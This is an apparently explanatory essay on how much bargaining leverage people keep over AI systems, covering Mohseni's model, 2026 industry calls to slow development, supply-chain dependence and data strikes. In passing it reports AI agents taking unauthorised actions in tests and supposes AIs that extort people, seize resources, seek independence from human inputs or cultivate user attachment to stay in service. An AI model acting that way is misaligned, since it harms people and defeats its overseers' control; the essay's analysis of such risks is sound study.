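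Computing power is limited, just as the venture capitalist's time is. Smith imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor could produce $200 in the same hour. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do.

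Mohseni accepts that people would still add something, so θ would be below 1, but replies that what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. In Smith's example, the AI produces $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor, so θ is about 0.91 and the AI could give up at most 9 per cent of the total for her help. If the doctor stands for everyone, people stay above their old welfare only if AI has made resources more than 11 times as productive in their hands. That could happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

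Smith expects wages to rise because people in a very rich society would pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He assumes that people own the AI and spend its profits, though one of his worries is that AI will demand ownership for itself. An AI that kept the profits would have no use for a doctor, except to keep its human workers healthy.

When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible rather than certain. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and people need energy and land too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might outbid people for fuel and even food. So he favours laws that restrict how much energy and land data centres can use. He also thinks chip factories are so expensive that computing may stay scarce without such laws.

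*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes a more formal argument for optimism. It models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Wages end up no higher than the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. But total wages never drop below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, work as before and produce more than they were earning outside it, which can't happen in an efficient economy.

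Restrepo's argument seems to contradict Mohseni's because the two make different assumptions about what people could keep. In a secure zone without AI, people would keep their old welfare if talks failed, so δ would be 0 and no bargainer could leave them worse off than before. Restrepo acknowledges that his reasoning fails if production also needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these resources and would collect the income from them. That answer is reasonable in a market where everyone respects property, but less reassuring if the other party could take the land and nobody could penalize it for doing so.

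Even if Restrepo is right about wages, and people could earn more than they do now, refusing to work would give them very little leverage. He writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in his future economy "we would not be missed." Replacing the strikers would take only a tiny fraction of that economy's computing.

People can keep their jobs and still lose pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a market of fourteen people where firms introduce AI that matches average human competence. All fourteen stay employed, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, because AI makes their skills less scarce. So if AI companies still employ many people, that is only weak evidence that those people could bargain for much.

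### Competing, generous or indifferent AIs

People might do better if several AIs wanted their help. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs raise their offers until the winner keeps only θ, the share of resources it could get alone, and people get the remaining 1 − θ. That is half of all resources at θ = 0.5, but a twentieth at θ = 0.95. Mohseni is right that competition can't create a need for human help. But it would largely solve the problem of an AI that bargains too well, because people would get the full value of what they supply. Competition is therefore very useful while AIs depend on people, provided that the AIs do compete. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might bargain as a single party.

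Another hope is that growth will make people cheap to keep. If AI makes the economy enormous, a comfortable life for everyone might take only a small fraction of it. Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them has no reason to spend even that. Growth does help if the AI cares somewhat. When θ is 1 and people can't harm the AI, he shows that α must be at least

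κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.63).

With κ at 100 and s at 10, this minimum is 0.94. If s rises to 100, so that people need only a hundredth of the resources, it falls to 0.61. If κ then rises to 1,000, it returns to 0.94. These values depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, so only the direction in which they change means much. People become easier to keep if their needs shrink faster than the AI's use for resources grows.

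Mohseni assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to their value to people. He concedes that this could be wrong, in which case moderate care for people may be enough for the AI to support them. This is probably the most hopeful of the objections, but people still couldn't protect themselves by refusing to cooperate, because the AI would support them out of care rather than need.

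An AI that doesn't care about people might still leave them alone. In a comment under his post, Barnett compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's goals. He argues that as people lose influence, others can harm them more easily but have less reason to do so. Unlike wild animals, which suffer when someone clears a forest, people could negotiate and make agreements. AIs might also adopt norms that protect the weak, since each could one day be weaker than its successors.

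Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. In that case δ is 0. But an AI can make people worse off without attacking them, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy. Farmers and states took over much of the land hunter-gatherers once used, often without seeing them as a threat. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone, but one that could always use more resources would have a reason not to.

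Another commenter objected that a negotiated peace can amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic in return for doubling its wealth, then come back with a larger demand, and people would have less to offer each time. Barnett replied that even this would probably leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much value overall, though he acknowledged he hadn't fully defended this claim. More value overall doesn't guarantee that each side gains. The power plant's deal with the data centre was worth more than the two could earn separately, but the plant still ended up with less than it had at the start.

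### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows from given values of θ, γ, δ and p, but not how those values will change. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and bargain better, people will lose more if talks fail, and the damage people can do to the AI will shrink relative to its output.

The assumption about independence matters most. If θ stopped rising at 0.6 while s stood at 10, a deal that left people better off than before AI would always be possible. Mohseni expects dependence to end once AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports him with a theoretical argument that AI is confining people's comparative advantage to physical work and work that is hard to measure, and that both areas are shrinking. It calls even people's advantage in deciding what AI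 should aim for "strictly provisional."

Acemoglu and Restrepo have modelled how new tasks for people can keep appearing as machines take over old ones. That has happened so far. Smith points out, for example, that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. Mohseni allows that it could continue, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end. But the history of jobs doesn't settle whether it will, because earlier machines couldn't also learn the new tasks.

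A single number for independence also hides differences between inputs. An AI might write all its own software and still fail within months if nobody repaired its cooling system. It might also run for a long time on chips it already had, so its independence over a week could be much higher than over ten years. The model doesn't include stockpiles, so it can't show how long a refusal would take to work.

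Mohseni's paper is a new preprint, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. He discloses that he used Claude, an Anthropic AI model, to help with the literature, mathematics and drafting, and says he reviewed the arguments and proofs himself. The condition on θ is easy to check because it takes only a few lines of algebra, but the assumptions about how AI will develop are much harder to test.

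The basic model also treats all of humanity as one supplier that can withhold everything at once. When Mohseni drops this assumption, he finds that groups that can replace one another gain nothing from the AI's need for what they supply, no matter how great that need is.

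## Who is able to refuse, and what refusal costs them

Suppose a data centre needs the output of one power plant, and two identical plants are close enough to supply it. The data centre makes 100 a month with power and nothing without it. Either plant could earn 20 by selling to a town instead. If the first plant asks for 90, the second can offer 85 and take the contract. They can keep undercutting each other until one sells for 20, because below that both would rather supply the town. The data centre keeps the other 80, even though it can't run without power from one of the plants.

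Mohseni proves that the same thing happens with two or more identical suppliers. Each names the payoff it wants, the AI buys from the cheapest, and the others get their disagreement payoff, which is what they would have had without a deal. If the winner were getting more than that, a loser could do better by asking for slightly less than the winner. Each supplier therefore ends up with only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. Differences between the suppliers don't help them much. If the second plant could earn 35 from the town, the first could charge the data centre at most 35.

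Suppose the two plants agree to sell through one office, which sends one plant's power to the data centre and the other's to the town. The data centre makes 100 with the power, and the plant supplying it gives up 20 from the town, so the sale creates an extra 80. If the office and the data centre split this equally, the price is 60. With the 20 from the town, the plants then have 80 between them, or 40 each, which is twice what they earned as rivals. The data centre needs electricity as much as before, but its supply is now a chokepoint, an input available only from one supplier or from suppliers who act together.

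Either plant could break their agreement by secretly offering its power for 59, which would win it the whole payment and earn it 19 more than its share. Unless the office fined a plant about 20 for doing this, the price would soon fall back to 20.

### Leverage for a few

Most people don't control a chokepoint. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 per cent of the population control what the AI needs. Even if the AI cares about nobody, this group stays above its pre-AI welfare until θ, the fraction of output the AI could produce without people, passes 0.92. Everyone else depends on the AI's care at much lower values of θ. They stay above their pre-AI welfare only if the weight the AI puts on human welfare, α, is at least 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and at least 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

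Most of this gap comes from what Mohseni assumes about the two groups. He gives the majority less bargaining power and assumes they would lose 80 per cent of their pre-AI welfare if talks fail, while the small group would lose 20 per cent. Given the same numbers as the small group, the majority would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. It is reasonable to assume that replaceable people bargain badly, but the example only illustrates the danger and doesn't show how large it is.

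The phrase "human leverage" can be misleading because only a few people may hold the leverage. A chip maker that an AI company can't replace might insist on a safety rule that protects everyone, or it might just raise its prices. Average welfare could rise even if most people became worse off, because the gains of the few who control the chokepoint would raise the average.

### Refusing together

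Suppliers who want to change an AI company's conduct face a similar problem to suppliers who want a better price. Suppose the company drops a safety rule that is worth 15 to each of two power plants. Each plant earns 10 a month by selling to the company. If both refuse for a month, the company restores the rule. If only one refuses, the other takes over its sales, and the company changes nothing. Compared with both selling as usual, one plant's gain or loss is:

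| | The other plant refuses | The other plant sells |
|---|---|---|
| This plant refuses | 15 − 10 = 5 | −10 |
| This plant sells | 10 | 0 |

Each plant does better by selling, whatever the other does, so both sell and gain nothing. If both had refused, each could have gained 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the rule were worth 30 to each plant, each would gain 20 if both refused, which is more than the 10 it would gain by selling while the other refused. Each plant would then refuse if it were confident that the other would too, without the penalty for selling that they need in the first case.

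Larger groups are also prone to free riding. If nine refusals out of ten are enough to make the company give way, each supplier can hope to be the tenth, who keeps selling and still benefits from the rule. Free riding is especially tempting in consumer boycotts, where no single customer makes a difference. Suppliers can reduce the problem by committing publicly, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave in 2023. A government can also forbid the sale, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips.

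### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI companies do most of the research that makes AI more capable. If they agreed to slow down, they would together be withholding an input to future AI systems. In 2026, many people at these companies said they wanted to be able to do this.

In July, employees of rival companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow development if necessary, because every company and country was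 under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder points out that they didn't call for a pause.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions would also hold in the version of the power-plant game where trust is enough. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would rather race even when it knows that the others have slowed. Reliable information about rivals might solve much of the problem if companies race mainly because they fear falling behind, but they need a law if they race because winning is worth so much.

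*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed measures of both kinds. Anthropic committed by itself only to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, but wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

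Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and said his company would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it would do little to slow a system that a company was using internally to build the next one.

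The US and China, the two governments that mattered most, were unwilling to slow AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued the year before in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that voluntary pauses by companies could not end a race between states that see AI as a route to military dominance.

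Anthropic nevertheless chose on its own to slow some of its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. He said no safety incident prompted the training delay, and the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

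Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

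Even a delay of a few weeks can hurt the company that chooses it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's plan, quotes him as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers who wanted newer models could get them elsewhere. The releases aren't evidence that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, because Google had probably trained most of the models before it knew about the delay.

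In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei answers the worry about free riders by saying that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals adopt the practice once they hear this. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits his account. But admitting evaluators doesn't set a company back by months, and candidates may be less able to reward a rival for falling behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, and that doing so encourages others to race as well.

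Companies sometimes stop work for their own reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate after their models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a company will accept a short delay on its own, but a longer refusal would need either a way to check on rivals or a government willing to compel them.

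### What people lose by refusing

Anthropic's 14-day wait hurts the company partly because it now relies on AI for its own research. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, the Straits Times reports. A company that refused to let AI do any research might therefore fall behind even if all its human researchers kept working.

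People who rely on an AI themselves lose something when they refuse to cooperate with it. Their net leverage is the AI's dependence on them minus their dependence on the AI. Suppose a city's electricity company could cost an AI company 50 a month by cutting off its data centre, which also runs the city's hospital records and traffic lights. If losing those services would cost the city 20 a month, its net leverage is 30. A few years later, the city has dismissed the staff who could do this work by hand, so losing the services would cost it 70 and its net leverage is −20, even though it can cut the power as easily as before.

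This subtraction is only a rough guide. A rich company might absorb a loss of 50 more easily than a poor city could absorb 20, so each loss has to be compared with what the party can bear. Refusal may also harm people who did not choose it. If the electricity company's managers ordered the cut-off, patients would suffer much of the harm. Customers also lose much less by refusing one AI company than by refusing AI altogether, since they can often switch to another model.

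Someone who stops using AI loses what it added to her work. If she has also lost skill by relying on it, she ends up worse off than before she used it. In Mohseni's model, this loss of skill raises δ, people's loss if talks fail. He proves that a higher δ never increases the share of resources people get in a deal and can reduce it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations performed without AI before and after the technology was introduced, 1,443 in all. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If lost skill caused the whole drop, withdrawing the AI would have left patients with doctors who found adenomas in about a fifth fewer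 examinations than before AI arrived.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the whole decline. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the centres performed many more examinations after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months on either side of the change. The decline is a good reason to measure how well people work without AI before counting on them as a fallback.

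People also rely on AI for company. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within about a day OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI owned the model and could have kept it switched off, but users' attachment made that harder.

The users won only temporarily, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. They were also paying customers, so OpenAI may have been more worried about cancelled subscriptions than about their distress. But the case shows that a refusal can meet resistance from people who care about the AI as well as from its owners. This didn't require GPT-4o to have a plan to win its users' loyalty, but an AI with the goal of staying in service would have a reason to encourage such attachments, particularly among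 people who supplied something it needed.

### Keeping a way to manage without AI

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing work to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to make decisions, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The city could keep a small staff who know how to run its services by hand and do so one day each month. If this reduced its loss from 70 to 30, its net leverage would rise from −20 to 20.

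The staff could be worth paying even if the city never cut off the power. When two sides split the gains from a deal equally, improving one side's disagreement point by 40 improves its share by 20, so the city would gain as long as the staff cost less than 20 a month. An untested backup is worth much less, because the city might discover only during the dispute that it doesn't work.

Doctors can retain their skill at reading scans by practising without AI, but nobody can practise a job that people have never done, and AI may increasingly do work of that kind. Practice also means giving up some of AI's benefits now. If AI helps doctors find more cancers, a hospital that has them work without it every fourth week will miss some cancers that AI would have helped them find. Competition also discourages firms from keeping spare staff, since a firm that pays for them has higher costs than rivals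 that don't. Firms may therefore give up their spare staff one by one, even if all of them would be safer keeping them, unless governments require it, as many require hospitals to have emergency generators.

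## How an AI's dependence on an input ends

An AI system, or the company that runs it, can stop needing a supplier by using less of the input, making it, buying it from someone else, or taking it without consent. Suppose a data centre buys 100 megawatts of power from a utility. Its owner could install more efficient chips and need only 70, build a gas plant next door, or sign a contract with another utility. AI agents under test in 2026 reached external systems without permission, so an AI might take inputs without its suppliers' consent.

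If the data centre switches to another utility, the first one loses its leverage, but the AI depends on people as much as before. If the owner builds a gas plant, it no longer needs either utility, but the plant needs fuel, turbines and a crew. Mohseni's θ, the AI's independence from people, rises only if more of its output could continue with no human contribution at all, so a company can drop one supplier after another and hardly raise it.

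Using less of an input seldom ends an AI's dependence on it, but it makes stocks last longer. Fuel that would run the data centre for ten days at 100 megawatts would run it for two weeks at 70.

### Endurance and replacement time

Endurance is how long an AI could keep running on what it already has after a supplier refuses an input. Replacement time is how long the AI, or those who run it, would need to get that input another way. A refusal interrupts the AI only if endurance is shorter than replacement time, and the interruption lasts for the difference between the two.

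Suppose a data centre has enough spare parts for six months, and their only maker refuses to sell it more. If the owner needs 24 months to find or build another source, the data centre will be out of action for 18 months. If a new source can deliver in three months, the data centre will keep running without interruption.

This assumes that the owner starts looking on the day the refusal begins. If the parts maker threatens to stop a year in advance and the owner starts looking at once, the interruption shrinks from 18 months to six, and the owner can also stock up during that year. A threat can influence people only if they know about it, but each month of warning weakens it. The parts maker also has to hold out for longer than the stock lasts. If it runs short of money and gives in after five months, the data centre will never have stopped.

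Manufacturers use similar measures to prepare for floods and fires. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project with Ford. It defines "time to survive" as the longest that production can continue without loss after a supplier's site stops working, and "time to recover" as how long the site needs to return to normal. A computer model removed one site at a time and calculated the damage if Ford made the best use of its stocks and other suppliers. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could have stopped without Ford losing any sales, while a stoppage at any of 408 others would have had a very high impact.

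The damage had little to do with how much Ford spent at a site. One of the risks the model uncovered was a sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention because it was cheap. An AI company might likewise depend more on the maker of a cheap valve than on a supplier it pays far more. But once Ford's buyers knew about the sensor, they drew up a plan to reduce the risk. An AI company could run the same calculation, so a small supplier's leverage may last only until its customer notices the dependence.

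A refusal also differs from a flood because a flooded supplier wants to start delivering again. Time to recover is a poor guide to how long a refusal would last, so the customer has to estimate how quickly it could manage without that supplier. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that when one supplier fails, several firms may turn to the same backup and overload it. An AI company that could replace a supplier in three months if it were the only customer cut off might need much longer if its rivals were cut off too.

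According to Supply Chain Dive, time to survive is longer than time to recover at every site in a robust supply chain. The article advises firms that could survive for 60 weeks to cut their stocks, because that is far more than they typically need. A company that follows this advice saves money but can't hold out as long if a supplier refuses to cooperate, so one that expects a refusal would probably pay to keep the extra stock.

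These measures have had at least one public test. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) recounts that Simchi-Levi and a colleague used them in February 2020 to predict that the pandemic would force thousands of firms to slow or close factories in mid-March. Many did so in the week of 16 March. But governments and firms were also closing workplaces at the time to slow the virus, so the closures are weak evidence that the measures correctly estimated when parts would run out.

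### Fast effects and lasting dependence

Losing an input can stop an AI quickly even if the AI could soon replace that input. Suppose a data centre has a week's supply of cooling chemicals and could arrange a new source in three months. It also has a year's supply of spare processors, but would need three years to replace their maker. If the chemical supplier refused to sell, the data centre would stop after a week and stay stopped for about twelve weeks. If the processor maker refused, the data centre would run for another year and then stop for two.

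The difference may be even greater over a longer period. The chemical supplier may have no leverage by next year if several firms are building chemical plants, but the processor maker may still have leverage in ten years if nobody else can make the processors. People who want to stop something the AI is about to do would need the chemical supplier's help, while people who want terms that last would do better with the processor maker.

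The time needed to replace a supplier can also fall while trade continues. Once the data centre's owner could replace the processor maker within a year, the maker's refusal to sell would no longer interrupt the AI, even if the owner were still buying every processor from that maker. Sales figures therefore can't show whether a supplier still has leverage.

### How dependences combine

An AI may need several inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Suppose it could replace 90 per cent of the research people do for it, 80 per cent of the electricity they supply and 20 per cent of their repairs. These figures are invented, but they show how the losses combine:

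| What people refuse | Output the AI keeps | Output it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 90% | 10% |
| Electricity only | 80% | 20% |
| Repairs only | 20% | 80% |
| All three | 20% | 80% |

Refusing everything reduces the AI's output no more than refusing repairs alone, because an AI with a fifth of the repairs it needs can't use more than a fifth of the research or electricity. The input that is hardest to replace therefore determines people's total leverage. If the AI learned to do all of its own research, θ would still be 0.2, because it would still lack repairs. If robots could then do 85 per cent of the repairs, refusing everything would reduce its output by only 20 per cent, and electricity would be the hardest input to replace.

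So people as a whole can keep a lot of leverage as long as one essential input remains hard to replace, but in this example the repair crews hold most of it. The calculation is simplified, because robots that could do only a fifth of the repairs would fix the most important machines first, and the AI might at first lose less than 80 per cent of its output.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to maintain themselves without people, including self-repair, hardware manufacturing and a lasting energy supply. Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay such technologies to keep their leverage, but warns that this could entrench a conflict with AI. If all 21 are essential, delaying just one would preserve some dependence. He also reports that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but this estimate deserves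 little weight because it is based on difficulty ratings he got from language models.

By contrast, when two inputs can replace each other, their suppliers have leverage only if they act together. Suppose a data centre can run entirely on power from the grid or entirely on its own gas plant. It keeps running at full capacity if either the utility or the gas company cuts it off, but shuts down if both do.

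An AI seeking independence would have to replace every essential input, but where several inputs could substitute for one another, it would need to secure only one of them.

### A microbe that lost its mitochondria

Mohseni cites two cases outside AI in which one partner stopped needing the other. One is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts. Nearly all cells with a nucleus contain mitochondria, which descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell. Mitochondria are best known for using oxygen to produce energy, but microbes that live where there is little oxygen often have shrunken versions, some of which produce no energy at all. The cells keep them because they do other work, usually including the assembly of iron-sulphur clusters, which all cells need for some of their proteins.

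*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) explains that *Monocercomonoides* uses a bacterial system to make these clusters outside any mitochondrion. Its ancestors acquired the genes for that system from other microbes. Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues searched its genome and found none of the typical mitochondrial proteins, though similar searches did find the proteins of other standard cell parts.

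Its relative *Paratrimastix pyriformis* has genes for the same bacterial system and has also lost the original one, but it still has a shrunken mitochondrion, which helps to process amino acids. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has a shrunken mitochondrion that makes neither energy nor clusters, but probably produces compounds it needs to form protective cysts. Both cells kept the mitochondrion for a minor job after they stopped needing it for the main one. Someone who looked only at energy would have concluded much too early that these cells no longer needed their mitochondria. AI companies might similarly keep depending on people for small jobs after AI had taken over the prominent ones.

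Complete loss of mitochondria is extremely rare. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) found no sign of mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides* or two related species. They conclude that the group lost them about 100 million years ago, the only such loss they know of.

This rarity is weak evidence that AI will go on needing people. Evolution can't plan a replacement, and each step toward one has to survive on its own, but a company can choose what to replace and hire engineers to do it. The mitochondrion's ancestor also had no way to refuse, because it could no longer leave the cell that needed it. Karnkowska and Hampl report that as it became part of the cell, it lost between 1,000 and 3,000 genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus.

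### American horses after the tractor

Mohseni's other case is the American farm horse. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960, fewer than three million draft animals remained.

Farmers replaced horses with tractors gradually. The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge and could plough but couldn't work among growing crops. The first tractor that could cultivate between rows came out in 1924, and rubber tyres, introduced in the 1930s, made tractors better at hauling. By 1940, tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the pulling power on American farms, yet about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* attributes this long overlap largely to the technical limits of early tractors.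 As with the microbes, farmers kept horses for the jobs that tractors couldn't do.

But the number of horses still at work may overstate how much farmers depended on them. Olmstead and Rhode treat the shift to tractors as a decision about when to replace long-lasting equipment, and conclude that it came much sooner than historians had thought. A farmer with healthy horses might keep them until they died, even if he would never buy another. An AI company might likewise keep technicians it no longer plans to replace when they leave.

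Farmers had good reasons to switch to tractors even though there was no threat of horses withholding their work. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed only five million, and farmers could use the rest to grow food and fibre to sell. The extra output almost certainly lowered crop prices, but a farmer who kept his horses would have faced the lower prices too. Government studies found that one of the main attractions of tractors was that they let farmers finish work on time without relying on hired help.

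The tractor also made farmers dependent on the sellers of tractors and fuel, whereas they had been able to breed their own horses and grow the feed. Critics, including the Horse Association of America, blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode think the cost was modest, since tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farmers' production and living expenses in 1955. By Ford's measure, though, spending doesn't show how much harm a refusal would do, and a farm without horses couldn't plough if nobody would sell it fuel. A company that replaced its technicians with robots could come to depend on the robots' makers in the same way.

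By 1999, the United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, nearly all kept for recreation, and their owners decided how many to breed. This resembles the position Mohseni expects people to be in once AI no longer needs them, when their welfare would depend on how much the AI cared about them.

Unlike horses, people can see a replacement coming, and they own property, vote and organise. They could tax or forbid the replacement, or insist on lasting terms while someone still needs their work. So the history of horses is better evidence of how dependence ends than of what people would do about it.

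### Questions to ask about each input

Four questions help to judge how much leverage an input gives people, and for how long:

- Can software replace it? Once an AI can do a job on a computer, its owner can copy it to many data centres within days. Tractor makers needed decades to put 4.5 million machines on American farms.
- How long would stocks last? The answer should allow for the AI using less once a refusal begins, and for any stockpiling beforehand.
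- How many suppliers are there? Their number matters less if the others have no spare capacity, or if they would all refuse together.
- Who profits from replacing it? If a replacement saves money, companies will pay to develop it whether or not anyone has threatened to refuse. If it costs more than the supplier charges, they may have no reason to develop it until someone makes a threat, and a supplier who stays quiet may keep its leverage for longer.

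## Training data and research work

Training data and research work consist mostly of information. A company can copy information at almost no cost and reuse it without depleting it, and software can produce some of it. People can therefore gain leverage from these two inputs only by withholding what a company doesn't have yet, such as unwritten articles and experiments that nobody has run.

### What people supply as data

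A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The people who wrote that text seldom meant to supply an AI company. The company then pays contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write good answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Users also generate data whenever they correct a chatbot or give up on it.

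In *Data Leverage* (2021), Vincent, Li and colleagues argued that this dependence gives the public power over technology companies. They wrote before ChatGPT, largely about systems such as search engines and film recommenders. They described three ways to use that power. In a data strike, people withhold data or delete what they have already given. In data poisoning, they supply data meant to make the system work worse, as when someone who hates pop music leaves it playing to mislead a music service. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

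Poisoning is closer to force than to exit, because it damages a model instead of withholding something from it. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering 3 per cent of the training data, or even less than 1 per cent, changed how well a system sorted items into categories. But if a company detects the bad data, it can throw it out, and the poisoners then achieve no more than a strike would have.

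A data strike needs many strikers, because each addition of data improves a model less than the one before. Suppose a model's error is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the amount of data. If a company with 100 units of data loses 8, its model's error rises by less than 1 per cent. If the strikers give those 8 units to a small rival with only 2, the error of the rival's model falls by about 15 per cent. That could worry the large company, but it would not restrain AI as a whole, since another AI company would have the data.

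### Websites that block AI crawlers

Websites have carried out the main data strike so far. In August 2023, OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot, its crawler, which collects text from web pages for training. To block it, a site's owner adds a rule to robots.txt, a public file listing where crawlers may go. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that August and 578,000 by November. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5 per cent of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

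In the latest count, from November 2026, the research firm Piperic found that 4.8 per cent of 71 million live sites told OpenAI's GPTBot crawler to stay out, as Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026) reports. Popular sites refuse more often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 per cent of the top million sites and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in late summer 2025. News publishers refuse most often. Roughly three-quarters of those sampled in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

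Some publishers now block every bot they haven't approved. Reuters and Time were doing so by June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), and the Wall Street Journal by November (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Smaller publishers often don't block AI crawlers. In South Africa, only 30.4 per cent of 263 news sites blocked any in 2026, barely more than in December 2025. Daily Maverick's *‘Extraction without compensation’* (2026) reports that this is partly because small outlets lack the staff and technical skill to block crawlers.

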